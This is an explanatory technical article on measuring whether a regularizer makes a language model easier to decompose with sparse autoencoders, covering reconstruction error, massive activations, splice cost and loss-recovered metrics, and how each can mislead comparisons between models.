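# Measuring whether a trained model has become easier to decompose

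## What it means for a model to be easier to decompose

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Most of this work starts by breaking the network into parts that a person can describe one at a time. Some networks may be easier to break into such parts than others, and researchers have tried to train easier ones by adding a penalty on the network's internal signals, limiting how many of its weights can be nonzero, or changing the activation function. Here, *regularizer* means any such change. Researchers test a regularizer by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it. The scores they use are indirect, and each can improve without anyone understanding the model better.

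### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer is that layer's activation vector. Many layers apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The entries of such a layer are its neurons. Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

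*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation. It treats a *feature*, a property of the input that the model represents, as a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must therefore let some of their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. When directions overlap, one active feature makes the others look slightly active too. But if every feature is absent from most inputs, overlapping features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the interference.

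Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Neurons can still be a useful unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks gave as sparse a description as the learned directions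 that researchers usually prefer.

### The sparse autoencoder

Those learned directions mostly come from a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a finished model. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set out in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, it has two steps:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The vector x is the model's activation at one chosen layer for one token, a word or piece of a word. The encoder, a matrix E with an offset b, turns x into a longer list z. Each entry of z is the activation of one *latent*. The decoder, a matrix D with an offset c, multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's own direction, which is a column of D, and adds up the results to give x̂, the reconstruction of x. The columns of D together form the *dictionary*, and its width is the number of latents, often several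 times the number of entries in x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by λ. Researchers want to keep *L0*, the average number of latents active per token, low. But a count changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow, so the loss uses the sum instead.

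An SAE could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction or L0 by shrinking all its latents' activations and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. According to Barez and colleagues, this is why designers usually fix every column of D at length one. Another design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token, which sets L0 directly.

A larger λ lowers L0 but increases the error. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced the method, reports a smooth trade-off, with no bend in the curve to suggest where to stop increasing λ. An SAE result is therefore a curve of error against L0, and a single point on it means little alone.

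### The claim under test

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, lists three responses to superposition: building models without it, searching for the overlapping directions after training, or combining the two by changing the model so that the later search becomes easier. Claims about regularizers come from the combined approach. Examples of this approach include a 2025 experiment that added an SAE's loss to a language model's own training loss, and transformers that keep only a small fraction of their weights.

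Stated exactly, the claim concerns two models with the same architecture, data and length of training. Model B had the regularizer and model A did not. A researcher fits a new SAE to each, at the same layer, and records the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at each level k of L0:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Model B is easier to decompose than model A if FVU(B, k) is lower than FVU(A, k) across a stated range of k, by more than the scores vary between repeated runs, while B performs its task as well as A does. The two SAEs must match in kind, width, training data and tuning effort.

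Equal task performance comes first among these conditions because superposition is useful to a model. In the toy networks, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by penalizing the sum of the hidden activations, but the loss went up, and they interpreted the penalty as deleting features below some threshold of importance. A model that represents less is easier to decompose, but that isn't an improvement. Equal average loss is also a coarse check, because many features of language are very rare (Elhage and colleagues mention people of modest fame, whose names appear less than once in a million tokens), and a model could lose many of them before its average loss changed noticeably.

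Width matters because a wide enough dictionary can memorize activations. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE of infinite width could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, with only one latent active at a time, and explain nothing. Using the same λ for two models does not ensure the same L0. If a regularizer multiplies all of a model's activations by s, the same dictionary has a loss of s²‖x − x̂‖² + λs‖z‖₁. This is s² times the original loss with λ/s in place of λ, so halving the activations doubles the effective penalty.

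The amount of training data also affects scores. In one comparison on a single model in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a tenfold larger training budget lowered an SAE's score on one benchmark measure from 0.892 to 0.809 and raised it on another from 0.659 to 0.671. Training time alone can create a gap between SAEs. In Xiao and Wilson's *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the difference in reconstruction between two sets of SAEs shrank from 0.0198 to 0.0016 with longer training. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), ask studies to compare SAEs at matched average sparsity and with matched data, and to report how they normalize the decoder, since that changes the scale of the latents.

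The SAE must also be a *fresh dictionary*, meaning one trained from scratch on the finished model. When an SAE is used in a model's training, the two adapt to each other, so a good score may show only that they fit. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, the write-up of the 2025 experiment, therefore discards the original SAEs, aiming to show that the regularizer had changed the model's weights. A fresh SAE with the same design as the original still shares its assumptions about what a good decomposition looks like, so a different kind of dictionary is a harder test.

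Most published evaluations of SAEs compare dictionaries trained on the same model. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, mostly on a single layer of each of two language models. Comparing SAEs on the same activations keeps x and the denominator of the FVU fixed, but x changes when the comparison is between two models. A lower FVU might then mean that the regularized model has a cleaner structure, or only that its activations are easier to reconstruct with low squared error. Work on single models is useful for studying regularizers mainly because it shows how the scores behave.

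### Decomposition and understanding

People train models to be easy to decompose because they hope to understand them better. There is a reasonable argument that decomposability helps with this. An activation space is far too large to study point by point, but if it splits into independently meaningful features, a person can reason about a few of them without holding the whole network in mind. Elhage and colleagues base their case for decomposability on this argument.

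But a list of parts does not explain how a model works. Barez and colleagues call features units of analysis, and identifying them leaves open how they interact and cause one another. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four outcomes that studies often conflate: whether the method recovers the structure that is present, whether a description of a latent predicts its behaviour, whether an explanation identifies computation the model really performs, and whether any of this helps with a task. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Low error at low L0 does not guarantee even the first, because both numbers could improve in a model whose SAE packs several features into each latent, according to the write-up of the 2025 experiment.

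Researchers still use decomposition as a proxy, largely because nobody knows the true features of a language model and so nobody can check an SAE against them. Error and L0 can be measured without labels or human judges. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good curve of error against L0 as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right for comparing two models too, provided the curve means the same thing for both.

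### How a score can improve without the gain

**The scale or geometry of the activations changes.** The FVU divides by the variance, which cancels a uniform change of scale but not a change of geometry. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along one direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so if the direction holds a share w of the variance, the FVU is about (1 − w) times the fraction of the remaining variance that the SAE misses. Their SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Suppose that a regularizer raises w from 0.90 to 0.99, and that the SAE misses 30% of the remaining variance in both models. The FVU falls tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.003, even though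 the SAE is no better at reconstructing anything outside the dominant direction.

Stretching can also change which features an SAE finds. Xiao and Wilson built synthetic data from 16 known directions and trained SAEs on versions that carried identical information but differed in scale along each axis, by a factor of up to 100. At a factor of 100, an error along the most stretched axis counts 10,000 times as much as one along the least stretched. The SAEs recovered the known directions with a score of 0.84 (1 is a perfect match) when the training version matched the space that had generated the data, and about 0.5 when the stretch was fully wrong. The best version depended on how Xiao and Wilson had generated the data, so there is no neutral scaling to impose on both models.

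**The dictionary or extraction method does something different on each model.** Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on latent activations to TopK SAEs for the language model GPT-2. The penalty changed L0 and the error outside the dominant direction by less than 1%, but it raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a second training run from 6.4% to 94.9%. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same L0 and error but differ almost completely in their most important latents. If a regularizer moves an SAE from one of these solutions to the other, the change in its latents may look like a change in what the model represents.

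Tests with human judges have the same weakness. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a protocol in which people see images that activate a unit strongly or weakly and then choose which of two new images also activates it. In an earlier study, people chose correctly 83% of the time for the vision model ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones, which should have reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of chance. People still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, apparently by eliminating wrong answers. Measured against these baselines, ViT-B/32 has the larger improvement, about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

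**The choice of settings, latents or tasks can favour one model.** If two models' curves of error against L0 cross, which model does better depends on the L0 at which they are compared. Karvonen and colleagues advise training SAEs at several levels of L0 between 20 and 200, because many scores change with sparsity whatever the method. The choice of latents matters as much. In five of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, on average between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Colin and colleagues selected latents more fairly than most. They used the same 559 images for every vision model and took the three latents that mattered most to the model's prediction on each image.

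This can happen without anyone cheating. A researcher who has spent months on a regularizer will probably tune SAEs on the regularized model first and carry the settings over to the baseline. Training can also produce the same effect on its own, as it did with Anthropic's softmax linear unit, an activation function that multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight, so that strong neurons suppress weak ones. In blinded tests, it raised the fraction of neurons that people could readily understand. But Anthropic's paper, *Softmax Linear Units*, warns that the change may work partly by "hiding" other features. Barez and colleagues describe how the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of features at small magnitudes, which a later normalization step amplified again. Gradient descent kept this mechanism, which nobody had designed, because it lowered the prediction loss.

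## Comparing sparsity and reconstruction error between two models

Reconstruction error at a given L0 depends on both the dictionary and the activations. Researchers usually judge a new SAE design by whether it lowers this error. The same test is the obvious first one to run on a regularized model and its baseline, but a regularizer changes the activations.

### Tracing the frontier

To trace a curve of error against L0, a researcher trains several SAEs on one model, changing only the setting that controls sparsity. Each SAE is plotted as a point, with its measured L0 on the horizontal axis and its squared error or FVU on the vertical axis. The points that no other SAE beats on both axes form the *Pareto frontier*. For example, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 32, 64 and 128 active latents per token, and the FVUs were 0.0083, 0.0068 and 0.0051.

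One curve dominates another if its error is lower at every L0 in the range compared. If the curves cross, neither dominates. The gap between them can also be measured horizontally, as the difference in the number of active latents at a given error. When Delisle and Tan halved the width of the GPT-2 SAE and kept 64 latents active, the FVU was 0.0080. This was only slightly lower than the wider SAE's FVU with 32 active latents, so halving the width raised the error almost as much as halving the number of active latents. The range also has to be sensible, since *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE trained at the wrong L0 learns incorrect features.

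The same penalty doesn't give the same L0 in different models, so Delisle and Tan tuned the penalty on their ReLU SAEs to bring L0 close to 64 in each model. This took a coefficient of 0.73 on Llama-3.1-8B and 11.9 on Gemma-2-9B. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) instead reused settings from SAEs built for other models, and the L0 of the trained SAEs varied widely between designs. TopK designs kept their sparsity, but penalties did not transfer well to models with different activations.

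### Why the ranking may not carry over

For a single model, raw squared error and FVU always rank dictionaries in the same order, because FVU divides the squared error by the variance of the model's activations, which is the same for every dictionary. Two models have different variances, so the two scores can rank their dictionaries differently.

Raw reconstruction error can fall without the model becoming easier to decompose. Suppose that training halves every activation in a layer and doubles the weights that multiply those activations. The model computes the same function, but the squared error of an equally good SAE falls to a quarter. A penalty on the size of activations encourages this change. Many transformers don't need the doubled weights, because they rescale the activations before the next block uses them. Activation norms vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and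 sites within the Gemma 2 models, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for those models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives scale as the reason for using explained variance (one minus the FVU) instead of raw error as its main measure.

With a penalized SAE, shrinking the activations can also make the FVU look worse. If a single latent z with a direction of length one reconstructs a feature of strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest when z = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature by λ/2, which leaves a squared error of λ²/4, or λ²/(4a²) as a share of a². Halving the activations while keeping λ fixed quadruples this relative error, as long as the feature stays strong enough for the latent to fire.

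Training can also shrink some directions more than others, and the FVU does not cancel that. If wᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, and FVUᵢ is the unexplained fraction along it, then

FVU = Σ wᵢ · FVUᵢ

where the directions are at right angles and together span the space. Directions with little variance hardly count. To take invented numbers, let half the variance lie where the SAE does well (an FVU of 0.05) and half where it does badly (0.35), for a total of 0.20. Now let training halve the activations in the second group, and let the next layer double them again. The group's variance falls to a quarter and its share from 50% to 20%. If the SAE reconstructs each group as well as before, the total FVU drops to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.11. The model still uses the badly reconstructed features as much as it did. Anthropic's softmax linear unit did something similar when it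 kept mixed features at small magnitudes for a later step to amplify.

The comparison also depends on what the reconstruction error is divided by. Some researchers scale activations by their mean squared norm, which includes the average activation as well as the variation around it. An SAE can reproduce the average with its decoder bias, without using any latents, so dividing by the mean squared norm would make the error look smaller for a model whose activations have a large average.

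Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens in two ways. The standard model had ordinary training, while the robust model also trained on inputs with small perturbations chosen to raise its loss. Elimadi then trained three SAEs on each model, all with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 32. The average squared error was 2.65% lower for the robust model (1.129 against 1.160). The relative gap was larger on normalized activations (0.0768 against 0.0877). If the normalization divides each model's activations by its own constant, the robust model must have larger activations, so shrinkage can't explain its lower raw error.

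Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the robust models' activations have a lower effective dimension. Any method with a fixed number of directions will reconstruct such activations better, whether or not they contain sparse features. The evidence for a lower dimension comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. In the robust models, the variance fell off more steeply from one component to the next. Elimadi takes the same result as confirmation, independent of any SAE, that the representation is simpler. The models also did not perform equally well on every task. Both kept over 99% accuracy at working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object, but on a task about ordering years the robust model scored 0.442 and the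 standard one 0.671.

### One direction can hold most of the variance

The most extreme differences in geometry come from *massive activations*, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens. They can put most of a layer's variance along one direction, its first principal component (PC1). Early feed-forward layers produce them, and they help implement attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their content.

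Delisle and Tan measured what this does to SAE scores in ten language models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. They recorded activations from the middle of each model on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, then trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. PC1 accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

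The squared error splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, so the FVU splits as well:

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

Here w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, and "content" means everything outside PC1. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is negligible. This leaves FVU_total ≈ (1 − w₁) · FVU_content, which held to within 0.2% in the nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it.

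| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

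Ranking these models by total FVU gives almost the same order as ranking them by w₁. Qwen-2.5-7B has the best total FVU but the worst content score, and its total FVU understates its content error by a factor of about 890. The table does not test any regularizer, because the models differ in size, data and design, but it shows that total FVU can rank models mainly by a property that has little to do with how well an SAE decomposes them.

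A regularizer could easily change PC1's share of the variance, because training is what makes that share large. At the layer where PC1 held 92% of the variance in the trained Pythia-160M, it held about 4% in versions of the model with random weights. The share also varies with depth, and in Pythia-1.4B it was 93% at layer 12 and 11% at the final layer. Whether the problem appears can therefore depend on the layer chosen.

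To correct for it, Delisle and Tan centre the activations, subtract the part along PC1 and train the SAE on the rest. They add that part back before passing the reconstruction to the language model. This *bypass* lowered the content FVU in every model in the table, by between 0.8% and 33.9%. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the content. Part of the gain comes from the extra number the bypass stores for each token. With 63 latents plus that number, the bypass kept 99.4% of its gain on Qwen and 68–80% on the three other models tested.

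Because ordinary SAEs use some of their latents on massive activations, computing their content FVU doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing two models. If a regularizer only removed Qwen's massive activations, the model's SAE would have more latents free for the content, and the content FVU might fall by as much as a third even though the content was no easier to decompose. Applying the bypass to both models means that neither SAE has to use latents on massive activations.

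When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's PC1 value on every token with its average, the prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, so PC1 is not noise. Because content FVU leaves out PC1, which the model relies on, it should be reported alongside total FVU and w₁, not in place of them.

### When the total points the wrong way

The total FVU can rise when the content FVU falls, so comparing totals can give the wrong sign. In this invented example, the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly in both models. The baseline has w₁ = 0.97 and a content FVU of 0.14, and the regularizer lowers these to 0.50 and 0.12.

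- Baseline: 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042
- Regularized: 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.06

Total FVU is 14 times worse even though the SAE reconstructs the content better, so a researcher who looked only at the total would probably abandon the regularizer. If the two models were swapped, so that the baseline had w₁ = 0.50 and the regularizer raised it to 0.97, total FVU would fall from 0.06 to 0.0042 while content FVU rose from 0.12 to 0.14. The regularizer would look very successful only because it moved variance into a direction that the SAE reconstructs easily.

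Delisle and Tan found a similar case in a real model, the vision transformer DINOv2. One version of the model has *registers*, extra tokens where it can store intermediate results that it would otherwise put in background patches of the image. In the standard model, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance across patches, and the SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013. In the version trained with registers, PC1 accounted for 4%, and the total FVU was 33 times higher, at 0.428. The content FVU rose much less, from 0.343 to 0.441, so the content was only somewhat harder to reconstruct in the model with registers.

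They also added a register to the standard model and redirected the output of just two neurons into it, without changing the model's weights. This alone made the headline score, total FVU, more than six times worse, raising it from 0.013 to 0.085, while the content FVU barely changed, from 0.343 to 0.349.

### Worse reconstruction with more useful latents

Even a fair comparison of reconstruction errors may not measure what researchers want from a dictionary. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested *whitening*, a transformation that gives activations equal variance in every direction. They subtracted the average activation, rotated the result onto its principal components and divided each component by its standard deviation. The SAE took these whitened activations as input, but they undid the whitening before measuring the reconstruction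 loss, so the target was the same as for an ordinary SAE.

They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, at two widths and several levels of sparsity. For TopK SAEs, whitening lowered the average explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794, so the FVU rose by about a quarter. But accuracy at *sparse probing* rose from 0.754 to 0.809. This test picks the one latent that best separates examples of a known concept from other examples, then measures how well a simple classifier does with only that latent. ReLU SAEs showed nearly the same pattern. They also improved greatly on two tests of whether different concepts have separate latents, while TopK SAEs did not improve significantly on either. The TopK probing result is cleaner evidence because L0 was fixed, whereas whitening changes the effect of a given sparsity penalty on a ReLU SAE.

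Some of the loss in reconstruction may come from weighting by variance. When Delisle and Tan whitened Qwen's activations, the total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value while the content error fell by 39%. But in Gemma-2-2B, both errors rose slightly. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the loss may also occur because whitening gives noisy directions the same importance as the rest, so the SAE may waste latents on them.

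Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size within one SAE, are another exception. Karvonen and colleagues found that they did slightly worse than other designs on the frontier but best on five of the benchmark's eight measures, mostly ones about detecting and separating concepts. All these results compare dictionaries on a single model, but they bear on regularizers as well. A regularizer may succeed despite a modest loss on the frontier, or produce a modest gain without making the latents more useful.

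### Making the curves comparable

It still makes sense to measure the frontier first. It needs no labels or judges, so a researcher can test many levels of L0 and run several repeats. It also has so little noise that it can reveal effects few other interpretability scores could detect. Across Delisle and Tan's five standard SAEs for GPT-2, the content FVU averaged 0.1406 with a standard deviation of 0.0003. The bypass improved this score by only 2.2%, but that is about 11 standard deviations. In Elimadi's comparison, the 2.65% gap was about 14 times the larger of the two standard deviations.

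Repeating the SAE training shows how much the score varies for one finished model, but not how much it would vary if someone trained the model again. Elimadi partly addressed this by using six strengths of adversarial training and a second set of training data, and the SAE results agreed in direction. A claim about a regularizer needs several models trained with it and several trained without it.

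The two curves also need the same rule for choosing tokens. Leaving out the first position lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen, so this step can't replace a direct check of w₁. Removing tokens with very large norms is riskier, because the same cutoff may remove different tokens from each model. The rule must also be the same in training and evaluation. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without very-large-norm tokens and then scored them on all tokens. The total FVU was 3.5, compared with 1 for always predicting the average activation.

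Scale is simpler to deal with. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* train on activations divided by one fixed number, which gives them a mean squared norm of one and makes settings easier to transfer. *FineScope* (2025) builds the FVU into the training loss for a similar reason. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, goes further and uses activations taken after the model's own normalization step. This matches the input to the next part of the model and stops tokens with large norms from dominating the error. Normalization can also nearly remove the PC1 problem. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the content FVU was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations and 1.03 times the total on the normalized ones.

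Because models can differ in effective dimension, each needs its own baseline. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with a version of PCA that keeps the 64 largest components for each token, again outside PC1. On Pythia-70M, PCA left 21% of the content variance unexplained and the SAE left 12%. On GPT-2, PCA left 36% and the SAE 14%. The SAE's error is lower on Pythia-70M, but so is PCA's. The SAE removes 61% of PCA's error on GPT-2 and 45% on Pythia-70M, and this ratio is closer to the measure needed to support a claim about sparse structure. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cites the same kind of evidence for SAEs in general, including comparisons with random bases that match the data's variances and correlations.

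A researcher can also measure the error after whitening each model's activations separately. In a space of d dimensions, the whitened FVU is the plain average of the FVU along each principal component:

FVU_white = (1/d) Σ FVUᵢ

Whitened FVU gives every direction the same weight in both models, so neither a dominant direction nor selective shrinking can lower it just by changing how much each direction counts. Its weakness is that noise counts as much as signal. If the regularized model has the lower curve on both content FVU and whitened FVU, and its SAE also beats PCA by a wider margin, a change in the spread of variance is unlikely to explain the improvement. If the model has the lower curve only on total FVU, such a change is the first explanation to suspect.

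## Splicing the reconstruction back into the model and measuring the loss

An SAE's reconstruction error depends only on how far the reconstruction is from the original activation, not on whether the difference affects what the model predicts. To measure the effect on predictions, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation x at one layer with the reconstruction x̂ at every token, and let the later layers carry on from there. The *splice cost* is the resulting rise in loss:

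splice cost = H_splice − H_orig

Here H is the cross-entropy loss, the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction has a splice cost of zero.

Training can shrink a layer's activations and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. This lowers the raw squared error but not the increase in loss from splicing, because the larger weights act on the reconstruction too. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, describes a case where this matters. At fixed sparsity in the middle layers, explained variance became inflated as model size increased, while the spliced models' behaviour got worse. The log attributes the inflation to how activation variance changes with scale.

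The two measures can also disagree about SAEs trained on a single model. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK SAEs improved on earlier designs more in the spliced model's loss than in squared error. At the same L0 and squared error, splicing in a TopK SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss by less than splicing in a reconstruction from the other designs.

### Putting the cost on a scale

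A splice cost of 0.2 is hard to judge on its own. Many researchers convert it to *loss recovered*, which Karvonen and colleagues define as

loss recovered = (H_splice − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0) = 1 − splice cost / (H_0 − H_orig)

where H_0 is the loss after *zero-ablation*, which means setting the layer's activation to zero. A score of 1 means that the splice did no harm, and 0 means that it did as much harm as deleting the activation.

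The trouble with this score is that H_0 belongs to the model and not to the SAE. In this invented example, two models have the same splice cost:

| Model | Original loss | Spliced loss | Zero-ablated loss | Splice cost | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Regularized | 3.1 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 90% |

The regularized model scores lower only because zero-ablating the layer raises its loss less. A regularizer that made zero-ablation more damaging would raise loss recovered without improving the SAE.

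Zero-ablation is an especially lenient baseline in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, because setting the stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed. In 2024, OpenAI spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. But a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute would reach the same loss as the spliced model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* recommends this compute-equivalent figure as the more natural one.

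It also suits comparisons between two models, if both use the same curve of loss against compute. Suppose that the baseline's training method gives a loss of 1.7 + aC^(−0.06) with compute C, again with invented constants. A spliced model is then worth this fraction of the baseline's compute:

((H_baseline − 1.7) / (H_splice − 1.7))^(1/0.06)

This is (1.3/1.5)^16.7, or about 9%, for the baseline in the table, and (1.3/1.6)^16.7, or about 3%, for the regularized model. The second figure is lower because the regularized model predicted slightly worse before the splice. Splice cost and loss recovered both leave out that difference, so researchers should report the original losses as well.

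SAEs are also hard to tell apart by loss recovered when they all score near the top of the scale. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, six SAEs for Pythia-160M had loss recovered between 0.956 and 0.970, but their scores for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier by deleting a few latents ranged from −0.271 to 0.204.

### When the spliced model predicts better

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token. A spliced model could give that token the same probability as before but assign very different probabilities to the other tokens, and the loss would not change. Many researchers therefore also measure the *KL divergence* between the original and spliced predictions, which is zero only if the two assign the same probability to every token.

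The two measures gave conflicting results in *ScopeSAE* (2026). Splicing in that paper's SAE lowered the model's loss, so the splice cost was negative and loss recovered was above 100%. But with 64 active latents, the KL divergence was 495, compared with 109 for a TopK SAE, and the normalized squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13. The paper explains that the SAE discards parts of the activation that do not help with prediction, which moves probability towards the correct token. On this view, the higher KL divergence is expected and not a fault.

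If splicing in the SAE's reconstruction lowers the loss, that may be a good argument for using the SAE to improve predictions, but it is a poor argument that the SAE is faithful to the original model. A researcher who wants to understand that model also needs to understand its mistakes, so a fall in loss should count as a departure from the model, just as a rise does.

### Training a model alongside its SAEs

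*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* tested a regularizer by measuring how much splicing raised the loss. The experiment used a small version of GPT-2, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The model had four layers and activations with 64 entries. SAEs sat before and after every transformer block, and training added their losses to the model's own, with a target L0 of about 10.

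The penalty divided each SAE's reconstruction loss by the norm of the activations, to keep the model from lowering the loss simply by shrinking them. This may only partly work. If the reconstruction loss is the usual squared error, halving the activations cuts it to a quarter, and dividing by the halved norm still leaves half the original penalty. If the sparsity loss is a sum of latent activations, it halves as well.

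The author then trained fresh SAEs with a range of settings and plotted splice cost against L0, averaging over ten independently trained pairs of regularized and ordinary models. The regularized models did better on most layers, but on layer 3 they usually did better and sometimes did worse. They also reached a slightly lower prediction loss. The author suggests that the regularizer may have reduced overfitting, since the dataset was small enough to need several passes.

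The experiment also measured a *compound splice cost*, replacing the activations at every SAE site in the same run, because splicing one layer at a time does not show how errors combine. Each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier splices have altered. The regularized models did better on this measure too when it was plotted against the total number of active latents across layers. The compound measure is more relevant to circuit analysis, since a circuit built from latents at many layers depends on all of them at once.

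Ten pairs of models is much better than the single pair many comparisons use. But the experiment's summary graph compares the layers at an L0 of around 50, nearly the number of entries in each activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. The curves near an L0 of 10 are better evidence that the activations have become sparse.

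The author warned that latents might merge several features and saw no sign of it, but based this on experience working with the features, not on a separate test. Measuring the loss after splicing could not reveal such merging, because merged features can still reconstruct an activation well.

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) used a loss score between 0 and 1 to evaluate SAEs on models trained with a different regularizer. During training, a mask kept only the k most relevant units in each group of neurons and attention heads and set the rest to zero. The training loss was the sum of the model's ordinary loss and its loss with the mask on. The finished model runs without the mask.

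This regularizer makes a loss score hard to interpret because it directly trains the model to predict well while parts of its activations are missing. Zero-ablation may then raise the model's loss less, which would lower the loss-recovered score for a given increase in loss from splicing. An SAE's errors may also raise the loss less, which would make the increase from splicing itself smaller. Neither change would show that the model had become easier to decompose.

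### Fitting the model to the SAE

A more extreme method changes the model to suit a finished SAE. *Low-rank adaptation* adds small trainable corrections to the model's weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. Training leaves the SAE fixed and adjusts the corrections so that the spliced model's predictions match those of the original. In the 2025 paper that introduced this use of low-rank adaptation, it cut the loss increase from splicing by 30–55%, and the adapted model and SAE together also did better on a range of other tests.

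In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) compared adapting every layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B with adapting only the layers after the SAE. Adapting every layer worked better. But if the SAE does not fix L0, the number of active latents, the layers before it can learn to activate more latents, which improves the reconstruction but reduces sparsity.

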